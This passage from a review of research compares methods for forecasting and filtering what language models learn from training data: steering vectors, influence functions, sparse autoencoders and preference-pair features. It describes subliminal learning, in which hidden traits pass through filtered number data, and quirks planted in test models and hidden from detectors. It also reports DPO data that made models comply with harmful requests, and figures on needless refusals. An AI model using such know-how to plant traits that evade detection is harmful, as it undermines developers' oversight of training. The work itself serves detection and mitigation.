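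Their explanation is that adding a vector that makes a model talk about cats, for example, also slightly shifts the probabilities of unrelated tokens, including numbers, in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the talk about cats but leaves the shifted numbers. A student with the same weights can reproduce those numbers by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. Consistent with this, adding the teacher vector to the unprompted model made the teacher's numbers more probable, closing about 32% of the gap in loss between the model with no prompt and the model with the original prompt.

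The account also explains why other models don't learn the trait. Training Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a cat-loving copy of itself raised how often it named cats from 2.0% to 67.7%, averaged over six runs. For students of other sizes from the same family, the rate changed by less than 4 points. By contrast, the Reagan, UK and New York datasets follow an earlier project on subliminal learning between different models. If these datasets do work across models, they probably retain some meaning that the filters missed, which may be part of what MDF detects.

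Adding a vector can predict which traits a student will learn. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the teacher vector to Qwen2.5-7B and recorded how often it named the animal. These rates correlated at 0.752 with those of trained students. Neither the vector nor training had an effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. Peacocks were an exception at first, since the vector worked but two passes through the training data did not. After ten passes, the student named peacocks about as often as the model with the vector added.

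Blank and colleagues' result supports simulating training more strongly than the MDF results do, but their method relies on information that a forecaster usually lacks. They computed the teacher vector from the system prompt used to generate the data. They also took the difference between activations with and without the trait, which removed what the two have in common. MDF uses only the finished text and subtracts nothing. It would be closer to their method if it subtracted the average activation on comparable normal data, which Wang and colleagues already had.

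Most post-training data is also unlikely to meet the conditions. Many people and models wrote it, and no single vector added to the starting model would make that model write the same text. Even a system prompt can be too complex for one vector to approximate, and Blank and colleagues found that traits from such prompts did not transfer.

### What the average leaves out

Averaging the data's activations is not enough to recover the vector behind the data, even when a single vector produced it. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) made teachers by adding a known vector Δ to a model and had them write number sequences. The students trained on these sequences could learn only an added vector, which the researchers could compare directly with Δ. The first training step pointed approximately along FΔ, where the matrix F measures how strongly each direction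 affects the numbers. A direction that strongly affects a preference but has little effect on the numbers is therefore nearly absent from that step.

Suppose Δ = (1, 1), and the numbers are ten times as sensitive to the first direction as to the second. The first step then points along (1, 0.1), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.77 with Δ. More data gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong direction. Further training corrects it, because a direction with sensitivity λ recovers after k steps of size η by the fraction

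$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k$$

With sensitivities of 1 and 0.1 and a step size of 0.5, the similarity rises to 0.92 after 10 steps and above 0.99 after 50. A forecast from the starting model's gradients reflects only the first step, which may be one reason gradients did not give the best forecasts for whole datasets.

In practice, noise limits this recovery. Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each token recovered Δ almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, but those trained on the tokens the teacher wrote, as in ordinary fine-tuning, fell well short even with tens of thousands. The outcome of training therefore depends on the amount of data, whereas the MDF forecast for Reagan barely changed with it.

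Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Experiments on open models generally use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank sets its capacity. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student named wolves 8.9% of the time before training, and 20.8% after training at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning with full fine-tuning, or when they replaced the usual Adam optimizer with plain gradient descent.

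Wang and colleagues used LoRA for the preference tests but full fine-tuning for the safety tests. Subliminal learning therefore probably didn't make the models less safe, and the steering-vector account gives little reason to expect MDF to predict the drop in safety.

The prompt also affects how often the student states the preference. The rank-32 student that named wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time when Nief and colleagues removed the default system prompt it had seen in training. A student trained and tested with a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT reached 97.9% at rank 8. MDF can account for a prompt if the forecaster includes it when running the examples and the test questions. But its formulas don't include the rank or the optimizer, so it gives the same forecast for two training runs that differ only in those settings, even if one instils the preference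 and the other does not.

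## Scoring single training examples and checking by retraining

The forecasts so far reduce a dataset to one average. If that average suggests the data will make a model less honest, the developer will want to know which examples to remove. They can score each example by its own projection on honesty. Training on the halves of a dataset that agreed or disagreed with its overall effect was a rough test of such scores. A sharper test is to alter the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model, and compare the result with that of altering the same number of random examples.

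### Ranking preference pairs by a behaviour

Xiao and Aranguri ran this test on the preference data that led OLMo 2 7B to comply with some harmful requests when they included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. After DPO, the model gave harmful answers to such requests 7.63% of the time.

To build a vector for this behaviour, they had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and collected OLMo's answers from before and after DPO, with and without an added instruction. They kept 150 requests to which only the later model, and only with the instruction, gave any harmful answers. For each request x, let r₁ be a harmful answer from the later model and r₀ a harmless answer from the earlier one. The behaviour vector is the average difference between the two:

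$$b = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x}\big[\bar a(x,r_1)-\bar a(x,r_0)\big]$$

The score of a preference pair is the cosine similarity between b and the pair's datapoint vector. A pair scores high if its chosen response differs from its rejected one in the same way that the later model's harmful answers differ from the earlier model's harmless ones. Most of the top-ranked pairs had a harmful request, a chosen response that complied and a rejected response that refused. GPT-4o had graded the responses and apparently rated the compliant ones higher.

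The starting model computes all the activations, but r₁ comes from the trained model, so nobody can compute b before training. The score can therefore attribute a change to training examples but can't predict it. To predict changes, a developer would replace b with a value vector fixed in advance, built for example from responses that comply with harmful requests and responses that refuse them. The rest of the score needs only the starting model and the data.

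The developer would then have to name the behaviour first, and few people would think to check whether a word limit makes a model more compliant. Xiao and Aranguri found a way to search without naming a behaviour. They computed a separate behaviour vector for each of several hundred ordinary user prompts, compared these vectors with a random sample of training pairs, and clustered the resulting similarities. One cluster contained the harmful compliance. Others showed that DPO had taught the model to use bold text about six times as often and to answer greetings at greater length. But this search also needs the trained model's answers.

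### What retraining showed

The dataset has 378,341 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri took the 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and either removed them or switched their labels, so that the rejected response became the chosen one. They then repeated the whole DPO stage and tested the new model on 120 requests from real users, with 100 answers to each. A judge model classified each answer as harmful or not, matching a human annotator on 90.6% of a sample of 500.

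They compared their ranking with two others. LESS, an existing gradient method, scores a training pair by how closely its loss gradient matches the gradients on a small set of target examples. Here the targets were the same 150 requests, with the harmful answer labelled as chosen. To reduce computation, LESS trains a small LoRA adapter on 5% of the data and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. The other ranking used a judge model to rate the toxicity of both responses in every pair, then sorted the pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one, with the largest difference first. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after retraining. Training on the unaltered data gave 7.63%.

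| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Behaviour vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

With 30,000 pairs, the behaviour vector did best. Removing its top-ranked pairs cut harmful answers by 63%, and switching them cut harmful answers by 78%. Removing random pairs cut them by 13%, so the ranking matters. But switching 30,000 random pairs cut them by 35%, so part of the 78% reduction may depend little on which pairs the researchers chose.

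The random rows also show roughly how noisy the results are. Removing 12,000 random pairs raised the rate to 8.18%, while removing 3,000 or 30,000 lowered it to about 6.7%. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they leave out chance differences between training runs, and a gap of about a percentage point between two methods may be due to chance. LESS's shortfall when removing 30,000 pairs is larger than that. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient similarity becomes unreliable further down the ranking, but switching the same 30,000 pairs worked well, which is hard to explain if the ranking was bad.

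Of the methods in this experiment, the toxicity judge comes closest to prediction, because it uses neither the trained model nor the starting model's activations. Removing the 30,000 pairs it ranked highest cut harmful answers by 53%. The researchers chose toxicity after they had found the problem, but many developers would have chosen it anyway. A value vector for harmful compliance might do as well with less compute, though Xiao and Aranguri did not test one.

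The switching results count against the idea that training simply follows the dataset's average. If it did, switching a pair should have about twice the effect of removing it, because switching both takes the pair's vector out of the sum and adds the reversed vector. With 3,000 pairs, switching did worse than removal under all three rankings. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that it takes some minimum number of corrected pairs to outweigh the rest.

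Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the behaviour vector, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. These figures don't include retraining.

Removal had little effect on the model's other abilities. DPO on the original data had raised accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 53.8% to 72.5%, and accuracy was 72.9% when the vector's top 30,000 pairs were removed. Switching the labels on those pairs lowered it to 68.2%, but switching labels on random pairs lowered it to 68.5%, so the drop seems to come from reversing labels in general. Neither removal nor switching reduced instruction following. Needless refusals of safe prompts rose from 6.8% to 9.2% after removal and to 11.2% after switching.

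Twenty language models wrote the dataset's responses, and a few of them were over-represented among the top-ranked pairs. Removing every pair that involved the four most over-represented models cut the harmful rate to 2.33%. The rate fell to 1.17% when Xiao and Aranguri chose the four models using each pair's best match with any of the 150 separate differences instead of its match with their average. However, this removed at least 90,000 pairs, and they did not remove four random models for comparison.

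### Influence functions

LESS is a simplified relative of influence functions, which come from statistics and estimate how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more. Suppose that training has found the parameters θ̂ with the lowest average loss over N examples, and that example z then receives a small extra weight ε. At the new minimum the gradient of the weighted loss must again be zero. Differentiating that condition shows that the parameters move at the rate −H⁻¹∇L(z), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Any measure f of the model's behaviour therefore changes at the rate

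$$I_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A positive score means that more weight on z would raise f. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N.

A model that is a single number, fitted to 100 examples by minimizing half the squared error, learns their mean. If the mean is 5, an example of 15 has an influence of 10, and the formula predicts that removing it will lower the mean by 0.100, close to the true figure of 0.101. The formula is less accurate for large groups. If half the examples are 15 and the other half are −5, it predicts that removing all the 15s will lower the mean by 5, but the mean falls by 10.

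The derivation assumes that training ends at a unique minimum, which is not true of language models. H also has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too large to compute in full for these models. For both reasons, researchers approximate H, most often with a method called EK-FAC.

### Scoring examples against a concept

Researchers usually take f to be the model's loss on a test answer. The most influential examples then often share words or subject matter with that answer, rather than the trait the researcher wanted to know about. Kowal and colleagues, in *Concept Influence*, instead let f be the activation of a concept, v · a(x), where v is a trait vector and a(x) is the activation on a test input. For one malicious test answer that happened to mention identity checks and privacy law, ordinary influence functions identified training data about legal terms and tax relief as influential,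 while Concept Influence identified data about conspiracy theories and crime.

They also show how simplifying their score gives others that take less compute. The first comes from also replacing H with the identity matrix and applying the chain-rule approximation behind the gradient forecasts. Replacing the gradient with the difference between the dataset's response y and the natural response ŷ gives the SFT projection from *Persona Vectors*. Leaving out the natural response as well gives a score they call Vector Filter. Replacing the gradient with a difference is a plausible approximation, but it isn't derived.

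| Method | Score | Needs the trained model | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | I_f(z), with f the loss on a test answer | Yes | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | I_f(z), with f = v · a(x) | Yes | 1,170 s |
| Projection Difference | v · [ā(x, y) − ā(x, ŷ)] | No | 142 s |
| Vector Filter | v · ā(x, y) | No | 57 s |

The times for the first two methods leave out the work of approximating H, so the real gap is wider.

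For the retraining test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had a judge rate the answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy. Concept Influence gave the best results for evil in Qwen on all four datasets. Training on all the insecure-code data produced a rating of about 1, but the rating was about ten times as high after training on a small subset of its highest-scoring examples.

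Projection Difference did best for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the model already flattered users somewhat, so subtracting its natural response helped isolate what the data would add. But both projection scores became less reliable when the harmful examples did not resemble the trait. On the mathematics mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the bad examples. So the two scores that can work as predictions are weakest on data whose effects a developer would find hardest to guess.

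Kowal and colleagues also tried a real dataset, the English part of OpenAssistant, in which volunteers wrote the conversations. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil rating of 0.8. The evil rating generally rose with the amount of training data, so part of this difference may come from training on less data. All these ratings are close to the bottom of the scale.

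### When removing examples changes little

Rosser and Lee found in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that filtering had very little effect on most of the broad behaviours that Olmo showed after SFT. They trained Olmo-3-7B on 25,000 examples from its SFT data, scored every example for each behaviour, and retrained without the highest-scoring 10% or 25%. Filtering with EK-FAC, a probe, activation differences or a judge model generally worked no better than removing random examples, with refusal as the main exception. The model still used bold text, presented both sides of every issue, leaned liberal and told users that their feelings were valid. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data did not make the model use bold in fewer answers.

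The same methods had passed an easier test, in which the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. The trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest lowered the rate to 12.2% with EK-FAC, 6.1% with activation differences, 2.7% with a probe and 0% with the judge. Removing 6,000 random examples lowered it to 13.9%.

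The arithmetic of averages suggests one reason for the difference. Suppose that the examples' projections on a behaviour follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. Removing the top fraction q changes the mean to

$$\mu' = \mu - s\,\frac{\varphi(z_q)}{1-q}$$

where z_q is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction q above it, and φ(z_q) is the curve's height there. For 30,000 of 378,341 pairs, q is 7.9% and the mean falls by 0.16s. If μ is 0.1s, because the examples nearly cancel out, this reverses the dataset's average push. If μ equals s, most examples push the same way and the average falls by only 16%. Xiao and Aranguri's scores were centred near zero, which may be why filtering worked for them. A habit that nearly every example encourages is much harder to filter out.

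This can't explain the failure to remove bold text, since deleting the markers changed every example that contained them. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that SFT brought out an assistant character that Olmo had acquired in earlier training. Training on coding examples alone also produced many of the behaviours, which supports this explanation. If they are right, a forecast from the content of the SFT data will miss these changes too, unless the natural responses already show the character.

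A ranking of training examples can be useful even if deleting the top-ranked ones has little effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find the SFT examples most relevant to abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had large effects in the intended direction, larger than rewriting the responses in random examples.

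A test on safety in OLMo 2 7B followed the same pattern. The model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, after training on the original data. Deleting the examples ranked as contributing most to refusal lowered the score to 0.825, while deleting random ones lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the top-ranked examples so that the responses complied lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random ones. Rewriting adds training signal that the original data did not contain, so this result can't show that the original examples caused the behaviour, but it does show that the ranking identifies examples that are effective to rewrite.

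Luo and colleagues also selected examples by their projection on a vector for unanswerable questions. Rewriting these examples worked about as well as rewriting the influential ones for making the model answer more, but much less well for making it abstain more. In many high-projection examples, the response was already an abstention, so there was little to change. A developer who uses projections to choose what to rewrite should therefore also check whether each response already shows the intended behavior.

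Subliminal learning is harder to filter because the examples show no visible sign of the trait. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tests three gradient methods on three models. Removing individual tokens with high EK-FAC scores prevented a significant part of the effect, while the other two methods helped little. Removing whole examples worked less well under every method, so a score for each example may be too coarse when the signal lies in a few tokens.

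### Are narrowly trained test models too easy?

The contrast between the financial advice and Olmo's ordinary SFT data raises doubts about much of the evidence for these methods, because researchers often test them on models trained on a narrow dataset to show a known, unusual trait. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, argue that such models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training. They ran 33 narrowly trained models and the original versions on random web text, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. These differences revealed the subject of the training even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the differences translated into words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments".

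An AI agent with access to these clues identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and it did over 30 times better on specific details. Minder and colleagues suspect the clues come from a form of overfitting, in which the model learns a constant shift towards a subject that every training example shares. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the shift, though some models then learned the intended trait less well.

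Their evidence is about reading a trained model rather than scoring its data, but uniform data should make scoring easier too. If all the harmful examples push in one direction and the benign ones do not, almost any method can tell them apart. The half-and-half datasets in *Concept Influence* have this structure. Xiao and Aranguri present OLMo 2's harmful compliance as a more realistic test because it arose in ordinary DPO without anyone planting it. But they tested only one behaviour in one model family, and that behaviour concerned refusal, the only one that Rosser and Lee could readily filter.

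Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that mixing in other data does not reliably make a trained quirk harder to detect. They trained 61 small models, each to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven different methods. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They tried to detect the quirks with four tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and hardly changed it in four. These results may conflict with those of Minder and colleagues because Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the quirk constant, whereas mixing can also weaken the quirk.

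How a model acquired its quirk mattered more. Quirks from altered pairs within OLMo's normal DPO data were usually among the hardest to detect. The oracle identified a quirk 16.3% of the time on average when a model learned it by imitating another model with a different architecture, compared with 41.1% when a model was trained on the quirk directly. These models have only about 1 billion parameters, and their quirks are simple. But the altered DPO data is a harder test for methods that score single examples, because the researchers know which pairs they changed and the rest of the dataset is real.

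## Predicting from named features of the data

A forecaster can start from the data by finding the features that chosen responses have more often than rejected ones, and predicting that training will make those features more common. This can reveal traits that are missing from a list of values, which projecting the dataset onto value vectors cannot do. For example, after DPO on Olmo's preference data, Llama-3.1-8B more often invented web links when asked about a sensitive subject, a trait few people would think to list.

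### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding such features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number in the new list is a feature. In the version used by *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), an activation x goes in, and the features z and a reconstruction x̂ come out:

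$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}} - \theta), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is active only if x extends past a threshold along the feature's direction. The reconstruction is the sum of one output direction per feature, each weighted by how active the feature is. For Llama-3.1-8B, this autoencoder turns about 4,000 numbers into 16,384 features.

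Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few features active. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes limiting the active features with a penalty on their size, while other versions keep only the largest ones. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They hope that describing each activation with only a few features will make each feature correspond to something a person can recognize, such as an apology or a heading.

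The features don't come with names. Researchers usually show a language model passages in which a feature is strongly active and have it write a short description. This label may be wrong about passages in which the feature is only weakly active. It can also be too broad. For example, an autoencoder may have one feature for bold text in Markdown and another for bold text in LaTeX. If the first is labeled "bold text", a developer who monitors only that feature will miss the bold text in LaTeX.

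In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels match the features they describe. They asked a language model which of two responses better fit each label, then checked whether its answers correlated with the feature's actual values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 labels for a dataset passed. The test was lenient, since with 300 pairs per label a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass.

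### Features that chosen responses share

Bhalla and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on Olmo's data. (The activations came from layer 24 according to the main text, but layer 20 according to the appendix.) They grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 clusters, then applied the clusters to 259,842 of Olmo's preference pairs.

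For pair i, let c_ig be the fraction of tokens in the chosen response on which feature g is active, and r_ig the same fraction for the rejected response. The score of the pair on cluster T_m is

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|T_m|}\sum_{g\in T_m}\Big(\mathbf 1[c_{ig}>0.01]-\mathbf 1[r_{ig}>0.01]\Big)$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a cluster has ten features. If four of them pass the 1% threshold only in the chosen response and one passes it only in the rejected response, the score is 0.3.

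To find where in the data each cluster is rewarded, the researchers sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the features that appear in either response, ignoring which response was chosen. Two pairs about graphic violence can therefore be in the same group even if the chosen response refuses in one and complies in the other. For each group and cluster, they subtracted the cluster's average score outside the group from its average score inside it. This removes differences found throughout the dataset, such as chosen responses being longer.

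This produces more than 400,000 combinations, and some will look striking by chance. Bhalla and colleagues kept only combinations whose effect had the same sign in both halves of the data. This filter is weak because a combination with no real effect will pass about half the time, but they also ranked those that passed by the smaller of their two effects.

A second version of the method selects pairs whose prompts share certain features, then compares the chosen responses with the rejected ones. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

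### Predicted and measured changes

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues sampled answers to the dataset's prompts from the model before and after DPO, ran the autoencoder on both sets of answers, and compared the change in each cluster with its prediction. The first version's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the measured changes (R² = 0.9). The version that starts from prompts had an R² of 0.58. They expected the lower figure because many of that version's prompt clusters each cover only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

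These results look much better than most forecasts from value vectors, but the tests are very different. The same autoencoder made the prediction and measured the outcome, on prompts from the training data. The result therefore shows that the model's answers came to resemble the chosen responses in ways the autoencoder can detect, but not that the labels describe the change correctly. R² also depends heavily on a few large changes, unlike Spearman correlation. A fair comparison would score value vectors and text embeddings on the same training run, which the paper doesn't do.

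The evidence on safety comes from separate tests. The method found groups of pairs that reward complying with unsafe requests, and the model complied with harmful requests more often after DPO, just as Olmo itself became less cautious at that stage. The researchers found the same change in two Olmo models and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a different preference dataset. A forecaster who always predicted that DPO would reduce refusals would therefore have been right all four times. The models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, so the data seems to have made them less likely to refuse in general.

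The more distinctive predictions concern rare behaviours. For certain kinds of prompts, the preference pairs seemed to reward agreeing with users' speculative physics, writing fan fiction on questionable themes, recognizing which benchmark a question came from, and adding links to answers on sensitive subjects. All four behaviours increased after DPO. The researchers inspected the links and found that almost all were invented. A fixed list would miss behaviours like these, but the paper presents them as some of its most interesting findings and doesn't report how many similar predictions failed.

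### Altering the training signal

Once developers know what a dataset rewards, they can try to stop the model from learning part of it. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts and test four ways of removing one. Data filtering deletes the examples or tokens that express the concept. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, so that the prompt accounts for it and the model has less reason to adopt it as a habit. Activation steering works similarly, but adds the concept's direction to the activations during training. Reward shaping subtracts the concept's score s(y) from the reward. In DPO, this amounts to adding a term to the loss for each pair:

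$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]+\lambda\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

If the chosen response has much more of the concept than the rejected one, the new term already makes the loss small, so training on the pair changes the model less. When the term equals 2, the pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.12. A negative λ of the same size would raise the weight to 0.88, so the same method can strengthen a trait that developers want.

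In a first test, the researchers planted traits in about 5% of the data, such as cheerfulness or a habit of bringing up goblins. The interventions substantially reduced the traits, though filtering tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits. Unwanted habits in the ordinary data were harder to isolate. Training against one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced emojis and tables too. Autoencoder features caused fewer of these side effects than other detectors but also removed less of the formatting.

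Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without making them refuse more harmless ones. The best intervention reduced each of the four rare behaviours on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. Questionable fan fiction still increased after the researchers filtered out matching examples, and they found a much larger cluster of it in the SFT data. As in Rosser and Lee's filtering experiments, DPO may have brought out something the model had already learned. If so, the forecast correctly predicted the increase but gave an incomplete explanation for it.

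### What annotators reward in public datasets

Movva and colleagues look for features in preference data without using the model that will be trained on it. They convert both responses in a pair to text embeddings and train an autoencoder with only 32 features on the difference between the embeddings. About four features are active for a typical pair, and a feature's sign shows which response has more of it. They fit a regression to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

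They separate the features that vary between responses from the features that people prefer, because annotators can't express a preference about something that never varies. The responses in PRISM come from 21 models and differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. The responses in Community Alignment all come from one model that was instructed to show diverse values, and they differ more in content.

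The researchers analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the features they found. LMArena collects votes from users who compare two models' answers, and the Reddit data ranks comments by upvotes.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
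| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Preferences often conflict across the datasets. For example, jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers who mix such datasets may be training on contradictory preferences.

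In one test, the features predicted annotators' choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766. The features captured 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. In another test, 60.4% of annotators' written explanations for their choices matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

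The test closest to a forecast concerned the strong preference against refusals on LMArena. Movva and colleagues switched the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of a standard benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, while its other scores hardly changed. This shows that the feature can be used to find pairs that affect what a reward model learns. They did not train an assistant on the data, so they did not test whether the preferences predict changes in its behaviour.

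### Asking a language model to read the pairs

A simpler approach is to have a language model read the preference pairs and report what they reward. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) uses a model to propose principles that could explain the choices in individual pairs, then groups similar principles and tests how well they account for the annotators' labels. This method needs no autoencoder, and its output is already in plain language.

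Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their method with the top ten principles from the other method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the annotators' choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When they put both lists into one regression, 34 features and 21 principles were significant. The principles did better on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight principles and four features remained significant. On LMArena, the principles missed both the preference for unsafe answers and the preference for Markdown.

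This count favours lists of specific, distinct features over lists of broad, overlapping principles, and the team that ran the comparison had built one of the methods. Models that read the data can also find the LMArena problem, as another prompting method cited by Movva and colleagues did. In Xiao and Aranguri's retraining experiments, a judge that only rated toxicity was a strong competitor. But a model reading the data can only report what is visible in the text, and GPT-4o found nothing when it read the data with hidden preferences that Wang and colleagues used. Neither the Goodfire paper nor Movva's tests whether a model that reads preference data could predict the effects of DPO as well as an autoencoder does. A developer would want that comparison most before building an autoencoder.

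### How features compare with fixed value vectors

Features can reveal the unexpected partly because they have thresholds. Suppose a feature is active only above 2. In one dataset, every chosen response measures 1.5 along the feature's direction and every rejected one measures 0.5. In another, the chosen response measures 4 and the rejected one 2 in half the pairs, and both measure 0 in the rest. The average difference is 1 in both datasets, so a projection gives the same forecast for each. The feature is never active in the first dataset, but in half the pairs of the second it is active for the chosen response and not for the rejected one. Features are therefore better suited to strong signals in a small part of the data, while projection can also add up weak signals spread across all of it.

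Value vectors have the advantage that their meaning is fixed beforehand, whereas a feature's meaning has to be worked out afterwards and may not correspond to any value. A developer who only wants to know whether honesty will fall can use the vector for honesty. With features, the developer would first have to decide which of thousands count as honesty.

The Goodfire method depends partly on the starting model, because its features come from that model's activations. Movva's features come from text embeddings and are the same for every model. Both methods compare chosen responses with rejected ones and leave out what the starting model would have written, so they would have trouble with cases like the Gemma and Llama reward models, where the same preference pairs pushed the two models in opposite directions.

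Features are easier for a person to check because each one points to particular pairs, and reading those pairs can change the interpretation. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs behind the 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts, so the penalty doesn't necessarily show that annotators don't care about the environment. A developer can also read the pairs that project most strongly onto a value vector, but a forecast from an average may depend on thousands of differences too small to see in any single pair.

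Reading the preference pairs can confirm what the annotators preferred, but not what a model will learn from them. The chosen responses in HH-Harmless are generally safer than the rejected ones, yet training on the dataset made Olmo less safe.
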